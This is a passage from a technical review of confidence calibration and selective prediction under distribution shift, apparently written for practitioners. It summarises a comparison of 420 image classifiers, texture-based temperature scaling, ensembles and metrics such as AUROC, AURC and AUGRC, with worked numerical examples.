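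How well a probe transfers seems to depend on how much the task changes. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) both found reasonable transfer between datasets of the same kind, but inconsistent results between factual questions and mathematics. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a probe fitted on mathematics problems with swapped letters still worked with most other typing errors, but had to be refitted for a new task. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), probes transferred best between related languages with the same script and worst for the most distant languages. For Japanese, simpler methods beat the probe on one of two datasets.

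A probe can also transfer between two tasks in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would accept its own answer on a second look, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is right. A probe fitted on language inference reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but one fitted on trivia reached only 0.587 on language inference. A probe that works on one new task may therefore fail on the next, so a developer needs some labelled answers from each task before setting a threshold.

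## Which calibration methods hold up: 420 image classifiers on eight natural shifts

A developer who installs a classifier at a new hospital usually has no labelled images from there yet, but can still choose how to train the network, how to recalibrate it on familiar data and whether to average several networks. Mélanie Roschewitz and three colleagues at Imperial College London compared these choices on 420 networks in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Their eight tasks use photographs and medical images in which the shift arose naturally, whereas most earlier comparisons used artificial corruptions like those in the 2019 benchmark.

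### The tasks and the networks

- Living17 and Entity30 are sets of photographs in 17 and 30 classes. The subpopulations within each class change, so a network may learn "bear" from some species and meet others in the test.
- iCam has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras, in 182 classes. The test pictures come from new camera locations.
- EMBED has mammograms in four grades of breast density. The networks learn from one scanner model, and the test uses five others plus a different type of image from the original scanner.
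- CXR has chest X-rays with or without signs of disease. The test X-rays come from another collection, with different scanners and patients.
- RETINA has photographs of the back of the eye in five grades of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. Training uses American pictures and testing uses French and Indian ones, and the equipment ranges from high-quality scanners to mobile phones.
- CameLyon has microscope images of tissue with or without a tumour. Training uses three hospitals and testing uses two others, which stain their samples differently.
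- DomainNet has 345 classes. Training uses photographs, and testing uses clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings.

In CXR, RETINA, iCam and DomainNet, the class frequencies also change, so part of the shift is a label shift. None of the recalibration methods in the study corrects for this, although the bank in the earlier example could do so with Bayes' rule.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained six designs from scratch: two ResNets, an EfficientNet, a MobileNet, a vision transformer and a small ConvNeXt. They also fine-tuned the image encoders of foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data. They used CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, and added BioMedCLIP for the medical tasks. They trained each design and encoder with five different losses, producing 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

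### Training losses that discourage confidence

A classifier normally learns by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The study compared this loss with four alternatives:

- Label smoothing, with K classes, gives the correct class a target of 1 − λ + λ/K and every other class λ/K. With the study's λ of 0.05 and five classes, the targets are 0.96 and 0.01.
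- Entropy regularisation subtracts α times the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the loss, which rewards the network for spreading its probability. The study set α to 0.1.
- The combined loss uses label smoothing and entropy regularisation together.
- Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 3, an image for which p is already 0.9 has a thousandth of its usual weight, so the network has little reason to raise p further.

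The effect of these terms is easiest to calculate for two classes and an image whose label is certain. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence approaches 1. But under the study's settings, the loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.99995 with entropy regularisation alone, 0.975 with label smoothing alone, and about 0.963 with both.

Before any recalibration, networks trained from scratch with the combined loss also had the lowest ECE on new images for seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score for six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Neither term of the loss was as consistent on its own. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was similar for all five losses.

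Once Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated the networks, however, no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Minderer and colleagues had found much the same for label smoothing on corrupted photographs. A developer who plans to recalibrate can therefore train with cross-entropy. The combined loss is useful when nobody can recalibrate the network afterwards, for instance because training used all the labelled images.

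A significance test on the networks trained from scratch found no significant difference between the losses for nearly all recalibration methods. This is weak evidence that the losses are equally good, because five losses and nine kinds of score make 45 treatments and 990 pairs to compare, so only large differences can reach significance. The 48 combinations of design and task also aren't independent, since six designs share each task's images.

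### Recalibration with photographs of textures

The study included temperature scaling and a version of isotonic regression that keeps the predicted class. A third method, IROVaTS, combines one isotonic regression per class with a variant of temperature scaling. It can change the predicted class and tended to reduce balanced accuracy on familiar and new images.

The fourth method, energy-based calibration, gives each image its own temperature. Mijoo Kim and Junseok Kwon introduced it in 2024 and reported the best results to date on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. It starts from the energy of the network's raw outputs,

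E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

which is low when the outputs are large. Outputs of 3, 1 and 0 have an energy of −3.2, and outputs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 have an energy of −1.2. The temperature for an image is then

T(E) = T₀ − θ₁P₁(E) + θ₂P₂(E)

where T₀ comes from ordinary temperature scaling. P₁ is a bell curve fitted to the energies of correctly classified images, and P₂ is one fitted to the energies of misclassified images and of some pictures unrelated to the task. If an image has an energy typical of correct answers, its temperature falls and its confidence rises.

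For the unrelated pictures, Kim and Kwon used photographs from a collection of textures. Ordinary recalibration methods don't get such pictures, so Roschewitz and colleagues considered the comparison unfair and gave every method the same textures. For temperature scaling, the procedure is:

1. Take the labelled calibration images from the familiar source and add texture photographs equal to about 10% of their number.
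2. Label each texture with a probability of 1/K for every one of the K classes.
3. Fit one temperature to the combined set by minimising cross-entropy.

Energy-based calibration instead labels the textures with a zero for every class. Because it fits by squared error, this is equivalent to labeling them with 1/K for every class, as Σpₖ² and Σ(pₖ − 1/K)² differ only by the constant 1/K.

No class is right for a picture of tree bark, so the uniform label penalises any confident answer. Suppose a network has two classes and its raw outputs differ by 4 for every image, whether familiar, new or a texture. It is right on 90% of familiar images and 75% of new ones. If there are r times as many textures as familiar images, the fitted temperature gives every image a confidence of (0.9 + 0.5r) / (1 + r). The table uses the four values of r that the study tested.

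| Textures relative to familiar images | Confidence | Error on familiar images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0 | 15.0 points too high |
| 2% | 0.892 | 0.8 points too low | 14.2 points too high |
| 10% | 0.864 | 3.6 points too low | 11.4 points too high |
| 50% | 0.767 | 13.3 points too low | 1.7 points too high |
| 100% | 0.700 | 20.0 points too low | 5.0 points too low |

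The temperature lowers confidence on all images without detecting which are unfamiliar. This helps on unfamiliar images because the network is overconfident there. In this example, the gain on unfamiliar images equals the loss on familiar ones until the network becomes underconfident on both.

Real networks can do better than an even exchange, because a higher temperature affects moderately confident answers more than highly confident ones. Adding 10% of textures raises the temperature in the example from 1.82 to 2.17. Confidence then drops from 0.988 to 0.976 for an image whose raw outputs differ by 8, and from 0.750 to 0.716 for one whose outputs differ by 2. New images more often have close outputs, so on average they lose more confidence than familiar ones.

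### How well the textures worked

The methods that used textures had the best ECE and Brier score on new images for all eight tasks and every training loss. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent across tasks and at least as good as energy-based calibration. The significance test found no differences among the methods that used textures. The advantage of Kim and Kwon's method therefore seems to have come mostly from the textures rather than the energy.

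The pictures don't have to resemble the task. A photograph of tree bark is much closer to the animals in Living17 than to a mammogram, but the textures helped in both cases. This is less surprising if they work mainly by raising the temperature, as in the example. In that case, they also provide little information about the new hospital's images. The developer can use them to measure how confident the network becomes when no answer is right, but has to hope that the resulting temperature suits the actual shift.

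The 10% proportion of textures needs some caution because Roschewitz and colleagues chose it from plots that included the errors on the new images. They set the strength of the training losses, however, using only calibration on familiar data, since a developer has nothing else. For most methods and tasks, no other proportion they tried was better on both familiar and new images. Using one value for all eight tasks leaves little room for overfitting, but the best value varied between tasks, and a developer can't find it without labels from the new source.

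An older method transforms the held-out images before fitting the recalibration. Tomani (2021) proposed it in *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* after finding that recalibrated networks remained overconfident under shift. It can work well if the transformed images resemble the later shift. As Roschewitz and colleagues point out, it can't be expected to work otherwise, and it is hard to imitate a different staining protocol by altering images at random. Another approach, recalibrating with data from several domains, requires labelled images from more than one source.

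A later method, density-aware calibration, measures how far an image's features are from those of known images at several layers of the network and adjusts the temperature accordingly. It can be added to any of the other methods. Unlike a single raised temperature, it should mostly affect unfamiliar images. In the study it reduced ECE substantially on the mammograms, increased it on the tissue images when combined with IROVaTS or energy-based calibration, and had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays. Distance from known images is apparently not a reliable sign of how overconfident a network is. A new scanner can change the features of every image without making the diagnosis harder, and a rare disease can look almost the same as a common one.

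### The cost on familiar images

On five tasks (Living17, Entity30, CXR, RETINA and CameLyon), methods with lower errors on new images tended to have higher errors on familiar ones. The textures made this pattern stronger.

In Roschewitz and colleagues' RETINA plot for networks trained from scratch, the recalibration methods' ECEs range from roughly 11 to 15% on the new French and Indian photographs and from roughly 5 to 15% on the familiar American ones. Choosing the best method for the new photographs therefore lowers ECE on them by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the worst method. If that choice is also the worst method for the American photographs, it raises ECE on those by up to 10 points compared with the best. At those extremes, more than 70% of a clinic's photographs would need to come from the new sources for the choice to lower its average calibration error.

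The ECE on familiar RETINA photographs rises quickly as the number of textures increases. It reached about 40% in the study, presumably with the largest number.

Usually the trade-off is more favourable. Among the fine-tuned networks, temperature scaling with textures had the lowest average of the ECEs on familiar and new images on six of the eight tasks. But this average gives both kinds of image equal weight. A hospital that replaces all its scanners at once will care only about the new images, while one that receives an occasional scan from elsewhere will mostly see worse calibration on its familiar images. If the second hospital knows where each scan came from, it can send the outside scans through a separate copy of the classifier with a higher temperature.

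### What fine-tuning a foundation model adds

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. The table gives approximate values from Roschewitz and colleagues' plots. Its ECE ranges are for new images and cover single networks and ensembles, with and without recalibration.

| Task | Balanced accuracy from scratch, %: familiar / new | Balanced accuracy fine-tuned, %: familiar / new | ECE from scratch, % | ECE fine-tuned, % |
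|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 76 / 39 | 97 / 80 | 10–50 | 4–14 |
| Entity30 | 68 / 38 | 95 / 63–66 | 10–40 | 5–20 |
| DomainNet | 56–60 / 15–17 | 82–84 / 33–38 | 10–60 | 10–40 |
| RETINA | 26–34 / 28–34 | 46–50 / 50–53 | 8–25 | 4–14 |
| EMBED | 68–72 / 65–68 | 72–75 / 69–72 | 5–9 | 3–7 |
| CameLyon | 99 / 91–92 | 99 / 92–94 | 3–8 | 2–5 |
| CXR | 55–65 / 54–64 | 55–70 / 55–70 | 6–10 | 5–10 |

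On Living17, fine-tuning doubles the accuracy on new images and removes most of the worst calibration errors, but on the chest X-rays it changes little. Living17 and Entity30 consist of ImageNet photographs, and the foundation models' pre-training data probably included many pictures of the "new" subpopulations. Few of the pre-training images would have been X-rays, except for BioMedCLIP.

Model size doesn't explain the difference. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. A vision transformer trained from scratch was worse calibrated than DINOv2, which has the same design and size but is pre-trained.

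Roschewitz and colleagues found that pre-training improved calibration on familiar images as well, which also seems to conflict with the 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues, where more pre-training made little difference on such images. But the smallest pre-training set in the 2021 study had 1.3 million images, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues' comparison includes networks trained from scratch, which for Living17 have seen fewer than 38,000. Some pre-training may help on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with further pre-training helping mostly on unfamiliar ones.

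RETINA also illustrates that accuracy is a poor warning sign of poor calibration. Most recalibration methods had larger calibration errors on the French and Indian photographs than on the American ones, even though balanced accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

Recalibration remains useful after pre-training. Textures still lowered the fine-tuned networks' errors on new images compared with their unadjusted scores. The combined training loss again gave the best unadjusted scores on six tasks, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images.

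### Recalibrate before averaging or after?

Because earlier studies disagreed about ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks chosen at random from those they had trained. Under every recalibration strategy, the ensembles were better calibrated on new images than their members were on average. Their Brier scores were also better, but the variance formula given earlier guarantees this when an ensemble simply averages its members' predicted probabilities. The lower ECE is more informative, since averaging can also raise ECE.

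Temperature scaling each ensemble member before averaging always gave a lower ECE on new images than scaling the averaged probabilities. But on familiar images, scaling after averaging was better on five of the eight tasks.

An invented example shows why. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members but less confident, so if the members are calibrated on familiar images, the ensemble is underconfident on them. Each cell gives accuracy, then mean confidence, in percent.

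| Scores | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated members, on average | 86 / 86 | 60 / 72 |
| Ensemble of recalibrated members | 88 / 84 | 63 / 66 |
| Ensemble recalibrated after averaging | 88 / 88 | 63 / 71 |

Recalibrating after averaging removes the 4 points of underconfidence on familiar images, but it also raises confidence on new images, where the calibration error grows from 3 to 8 points. Without recalibration, the underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence that the shift causes, as it did for the newer ImageNet networks that looked well calibrated in light fog.

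Textures, the best step for a single network, often made ensembles worse. On new images, the harm was clearest for the medical datasets RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and it was greater still on familiar images. The example suggests that textures may make ensembles too underconfident. If they lowered the members' confidence by another 8 points, the ensemble would be underconfident by 12 points on familiar images and by 5 on new ones. However, textures also hurt when Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated after averaging, although by the example's reasoning they should then have helped on new images. Roschewitz and colleagues don't explain the harm either.

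Their best results overall came from fine-tuned foundation models, each recalibrated by ordinary temperature scaling and then averaged. These ensembles may have an advantage because their three foundation models start with different weights, so they are more likely to disagree than the copies of DistilBERT that Seligmann and colleagues averaged without benefit. Averaging three fine-tuned copies of one foundation model probably wouldn't give the same gain.

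The study left out Bayesian neural networks, such as the variational inference models in the 2019 benchmark. Roschewitz and colleagues refer readers to Seligmann and colleagues for these, who found ensembles more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method.

### Agreement with other recent tests

Hekler and colleagues tested recalibration without textures on corrupted ImageNet photographs. It worked well on clean images and at the two lowest corruption strengths, but lost most of its effect at higher ones. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, also lost their advantage over temperature scaling as the corruption became stronger. Both studies suggest that under shift, the shape of the correction matters less than the images used to fit it. A flexible curve can follow the familiar data more closely, but the extra detail doesn't carry over to shifted images.

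*Beyond Accuracy* tested these standard methods on satellite images under simulated cloud and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that they can't really repair calibration under shift after training. But it fitted its temperature on clear images only, the condition in which Roschewitz's team also found temperature scaling weak. The two studies also cover different subjects, as none of the Roschewitz team's eight tasks uses satellite images. It would be worth testing whether textures help under cloud.

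In *Beyond Accuracy*, the only method that did clearly better replaced the usual final classifier with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between an input and the training examples, and becomes less certain as that similarity decreases. Under heavy cloud, it had about half the overconfidence of the ordinary classifier at similar accuracy. The paper measured this with a signed version of the ECE, in which overconfidence at one confidence level can offset underconfidence at another, so the true improvement may be smaller.

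### What the averages leave out

Roschewitz and colleagues averaged most of their results over four to six designs and over all the new sources in a task. EMBED has six sets of new images, with between 498 and 108,369 images each. A method that works on five of them and fails badly on the sixth can still have a good average, even though it would fail at a hospital with the sixth scanner. The smallest set also gives a noisy result. With 498 images spread evenly over ten bins and an accuracy of 70%, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 5% by chance, which is as large as many of the errors in the comparison.

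The study measured ECE and Brier score but not grouping loss, so its results don't show whether a method leaves opposite errors that cancel out within a confidence level. For temperature scaling on the two-class tasks, CXR and CameLyon, the earlier proof about recalibration partly answers this, because it shows that adding textures doesn't change the grouping loss. The improvement in Brier score therefore comes entirely from calibration.

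Energy-based and density-aware calibration could change this. They can give different scores to two images with the same original confidence if the images differ in energy or in distance from known images. This lowers the grouping loss if one group of images really is less likely to be classified correctly, but can raise it if the energy is misleading. ECE is barely affected by either change, and the Brier score combines the change in grouping loss with the change in calibration loss. Temperature scaling with textures matched energy-based calibration on both measures, so any gain from separating such images was probably small on average, though it may have been large for a particular scanner or group of patients.

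## Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

Roschewitz and colleagues judged calibration methods by ECE and Brier score. A hospital that automatically files the scans its classifier is most confident about also needs to know how many it can file before errors become too frequent, which neither measure shows. This use of a classifier is called selective prediction. The classifier labels a case only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the other cases on. Coverage is the share of cases it labels, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

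A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) shows one for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The network misclassifies about 5% of all test images but only about 0.5% of the 80% in which it is most confident. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

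AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the scores rank right answers against wrong ones, while AURC also depends on the fraction of answers that are wrong.

### Ten answers in two orders

Suppose two models each answer ten questions with the same ten confidence scores, and each gets seven right. The error rate in each row of the table covers all answers from the top row down to that one.

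| Score | Model A | Error rate, A | Model B | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 0% | wrong | 33% |
| 0.88 | right | 0% | right | 25% |
| 0.86 | right | 0% | right | 20% |
| 0.54 | right | 0% | right | 17% |
| 0.52 | right | 0% | wrong | 29% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 13% | right | 25% |
| 0.48 | wrong | 22% | wrong | 33% |
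| 0.46 | wrong | 30% | right | 30% |

With bins of width 0.2, both models have an ECE of 10%, because average confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each bin. The top five scores average 0.90, with an accuracy of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. The bottom five average 0.50, with an accuracy of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

A user can accept seven of A's answers without a mistake, but only two of B's. The AURC is 0.065 for A and 0.212 for B, and the AUROC is 1 for A and 0.62 for B. A's Brier score is also better (0.119 against 0.211), though with real data a difference in Brier score could come from calibration alone.

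### What recalibration does to the order

Lowering all scores can repair calibration without making them more useful for finding errors. Suppose that on new data a model gives ten answers a score of 0.9, of which six are right, and ten answers a score of 0.8, of which five are right. Subtracting 0.3 from every score reduces the ECE from 30% to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.55, and no threshold brings the error rate among accepted answers below 40%. Any strictly increasing recalibration also leaves the AUROC and the lowest achievable error rate unchanged. Isotonic regression can lose some of the order, because each flat step gives several old scores the same new value.

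With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the order too, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two raw outputs. With more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Take one picture with raw outputs of 10, 8.8 and 0 and another with 2, 0 and 0:

| Picture | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One close rival | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Two distant rivals | 0.79 | 0.58 |

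The second picture starts with the higher confidence, but raising the temperature increases the probability of both competing classes, so its confidence falls below the first picture's. Whether such changes in ranking help depends on which kind of picture the network gets wrong more often, which can only be determined with labelled data.

Galil and colleagues measured how temperature scaling affects AUROC on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using 5,000 to fit the temperature and 45,000 for testing. Scaling usually raised AUROC, but it tended to reduce AUROC for overconfident networks, which have a fitted temperature above 1. Distribution shift usually requires lowering confidence too, and the texture photographs in Roschewitz and colleagues' study work mainly by raising the temperature. That study did not measure AUROC, so the textures may have made the networks' confidence less useful for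 separating right answers from wrong ones.

### 523 classifiers on familiar photographs

Galil and colleagues compared 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85, and had almost no relation to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.03). Networks with a lower ECE tended to have a higher AUROC, with a correlation of −0.44, but this depended on the architecture. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 versions of XCiT, a type of vision transformer. Choosing an XCiT for its low ECE would therefore tend to select one whose confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

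These differences matter most to users who need very high accuracy. The largest EfficientNet-V2 is more accurate overall than the small vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence threshold raises its accuracy above 95%. The transformer exceeds 95% whenever the threshold keeps fewer than half of the photographs. The best network in the study, also a vision transformer, reached 99% accuracy on 47% of the photographs, and no network of any other design did so on more than 30%.

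Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved both AUROC and ECE more than the other training methods in the study. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet made little difference to either. This agrees with the earlier finding that pre-training improves calibration mainly on unfamiliar images, since the study included none.

### Ranking under different kinds of shift

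Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested how well confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors on shifted images. They used small convolutional networks and a pre-trained vision transformer, and averaged most results over five training runs. The table shows the transformer's results with its highest class probability as the confidence score. Each cell gives the value on familiar images, then on shifted test images.

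| Shift | Accuracy in % | AUROC | ECE in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subpopulations of 13 classes | 97.9 / 75.9 | 0.943 / 0.782 | 2 / 21 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 99.6 / 83.4 | 0.981 / 0.786 | 0 / 14 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations | 72.8 / 74.0 | 0.865 / 0.890 | 19 / 17 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98.8 / 93.2 | 0.949 / 0.928 | 1 / 6 |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with CIFAR-100 | 98.8 / 47.1 | 0.949 / 0.972 | 1 / 48 |
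| CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers | 98.8 / 25.4 | 0.949 / 0.988 | 1 / 69 |

Calibration and ranking both got worse on the new subpopulations and the new hospital's images. Recalibrating with labels from the hospital could remove the 14% ECE, but for this two-class task it would leave the AUROC at 0.786.

In the last two rows, confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones very well, but it was badly calibrated. No class is correct for a house number, so every answer on one is wrong. Mean confidence in that test may have been as high as 94%, although only a quarter of the answers were right. Yet a right answer on a CIFAR-10 image nearly always had a higher score than an answer on a house number. This can happen if the CIFAR-10 images score 0.9999 and the house numbers 0.93. A threshold of 0.99 would then filter out the house numbers, even though 0.93 is far too high a confidence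 for answers that are always wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues removed the network's errors on familiar images from the tests in those two rows, so the figures compare right answers with foreign images only. The rise in AUROC therefore does not mean that the network got better at detecting its mistakes.

Scores crowded near 1 also cause a numerical problem. In standard 32-bit precision, many of the transformer's scores round to exactly 1 and become ties. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859, and 16-bit precision lowered it to 0.693. The rounding alters each score so little that ECE would hardly change. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision, or applying temperature scaling before converting the outputs to probabilities.

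They also argue that a user who only needs a confidence threshold can choose it on labelled validation data, without calibration. That works as long as the data stay the same. In their test on CIFAR-100, a threshold chosen to keep the error rate below 15% held on familiar images but began to fail on corrupted ones.

### Specialised scores against the plain one

Many papers propose replacements for the highest class probability. ConfidNet trains an additional network to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses that output as a measure of doubt. Jaeger and colleagues compared these two methods with the highest class probability and with an average over 50 dropout passes. The table gives the AURC of the convolutional networks on shifted images, in thousandths.

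| Confidence score | New subpopulations | New hospital | New camera locations | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 175 | 143 | 69.5 | 93.0 |
| The same, averaged over dropout | 173 | 151 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| ConfidNet | 176 | 132 | 144 | 88.8 |
| Deep Gamblers | 185 | 218 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

ConfidNet did best on data from the new hospital, but on the wildlife pictures its AURC was twice that of the plain score. None of the specialised methods beat the plain score across all the shifts. The comparison dates from 2022 and uses older convolutional designs, so a newer method could do better, but its developers would have to show this on several kinds of shift.

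Dropout is not a safe default either. On the new hospital's images, the vision transformer's accuracy was 83.4% without dropout and 60.5% with it, and its AURC rose from 62.5 to 304. Galil and colleagues tried dropout on several MobileNet and VGG networks, using entropy as the score, and AUROC fell for every network.

Methods for detecting unfamiliar images have a different weakness. One measures the Mahalanobis distance, or how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, allowing for how widely each feature normally varies. On CIFAR-10 mixed with pictures of other objects, it had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.953 for the plain score. But on the new subpopulations, its AUROC was 0.634, compared with 0.782 for the plain score. As with density-aware calibration, distance from the training images does not reliably indicate a mistake, so filtering by it discards many right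 answers.

### When familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive together

Most of these tests use either familiar or shifted data, but a deployed system usually gets both. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied such a mixture. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are stretches of text from Wikipedia passages. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, including trivia and questions about news articles. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18 to 48% of those from the other collections.

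The model's confidence was too low on SQuAD and too high elsewhere. Among answers given a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD and 45% on the other collections. If each source supplies half the answers at that score, 62.5% of them are right, and an ordinary calibration check would show almost no error. The variance of the true probabilities at that score would be at least 0.175², or about 0.031. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found errors that cancel in the same way in image classifiers. Here the errors also worsen the ranking of answers by confidence, because a SQuAD answer with a slightly lower score can be much more likely to be right than a trivia answer with a higher one.

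To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. This model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its inputs were BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on data from SQuAD and one other collection, which was never the one used in the test. The table gives averages over all 20 pairs of collections.

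| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the extra collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and the extra collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The second model lets the system answer about eight more questions in every hundred at the same accuracy. Passage length accounts for more than half of this gain, since coverage at 80% accuracy drops to 51.7% without it. Length differs greatly between the collections, so it probably helps the second model identify a question's source. The gain might therefore be smaller on a new source with passages of familiar length. When all the test questions came from one source, BERT's own probability did about as well as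 the second model.

Part of the gap to a perfect ranking comes from labels that count acceptable answers as wrong. For one pair of collections, Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong, and 62 were acceptable but didn't match the reference. They also found that when some labelled questions from the new source are available, training BERT itself on them works better than training the second model on them.

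BERT is a small model by current standards, but training on several sources also helped the probes for large language models in *The Confidence Manifold*.

### Abstaining can widen gaps between groups

Even when the overall curve is good, abstaining can make results worse for a particular group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which models are known to rely on misleading cues. One task was detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

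On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model answered fewer cases. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results varied:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy in this group fell as the threshold rose.
- On the X-rays, on pictures of birds and on online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all cases, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

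Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but spreads its abstentions over the groups at random. The real models were less accurate on the worst group than the hypothetical ones.

To explain the pattern, they used the margin, which is the confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Confidence here is ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class, so a threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The model gives a right answer if the margin is at least 1, gives a wrong one if it is −1 or less, and otherwise abstains. Suppose that the margins in each of three groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

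| Mean margin of the group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy above the threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the third group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so a higher threshold removes right answers faster than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal, abstaining raises a group's accuracy on the answered cases if its accuracy on all cases is above 50%, and lowers it if that figure is below 50%.

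The cause is again that answers with the same score have different probabilities of being right in different groups. If the scores were calibrated within each group, at least 88% of the answers above a threshold of 0.88 would be right in every group. A group whose accuracy falls as the threshold rises can't have calibrated scores, even if calibration looks good over all cases.

Jones and colleagues also trained models with a method that focuses on the group with the highest loss, which gave all groups similar accuracy before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. But the method requires group labels in training, and a developer who doesn't know that chest tubes matter won't have recorded them.

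### Which measure to compare models by

Researchers disagree about which single metric to use for ranking these systems. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse. If training adds mistakes that are easy to spot, a larger share of the mistakes will rank low in confidence. On CIFAR-100, for example, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout average (0.889 against 0.875), but the dropout network was more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and had the better AURC.

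Galil and colleagues object that AURC mostly reflects accuracy. A model that gives every answer the same confidence score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, however accurate it is. But if one such model is right 20% of the time and another 80%, their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2. Galil and colleagues prefer AUROC, or the coverage a model can reach at a required accuracy.

Distribution shift makes this objection more serious, because accuracy usually falls. On the new subpopulations, the vision transformer's AURC rose from 0.002 to 0.105. With the same accuracies and a perfect ranking, in which every mistake has lower confidence than every right answer, it would still have risen from about 0.0002 to 0.032, which is nearly a third of the actual increase.

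According to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), none of the existing measures that average over thresholds meets the requirements for a full evaluation, AURC least of all. The paper proposes AUGRC instead, which divides the number of accepted errors at each threshold by the number of all cases, whereas AURC divides it by the number of accepted cases. If ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the AURC and one in last place adds 0.01, so a single confident mistake can dominate the score. For AUGRC, the figures are 0.10 and 0.01. AUGRC still depends on accuracy, so it only partly answers Galil and colleagues' objection.

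Much of the dispute disappears for a particular application. When the required accuracy is known, Galil and colleagues consider coverage at that accuracy the most natural measure, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that a single point on the curve may be more suitable than the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws* likewise suggests restricting AUGRC to the relevant part of the curve. However, a single point is a noisy measure. If a hospital has 500 labelled scans and wants 99% accuracy on the most confident half, a classifier that gets two of those 250 scans wrong meets the target, and one that gets three wrong misses it.

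## Checking confidence scores before deployment

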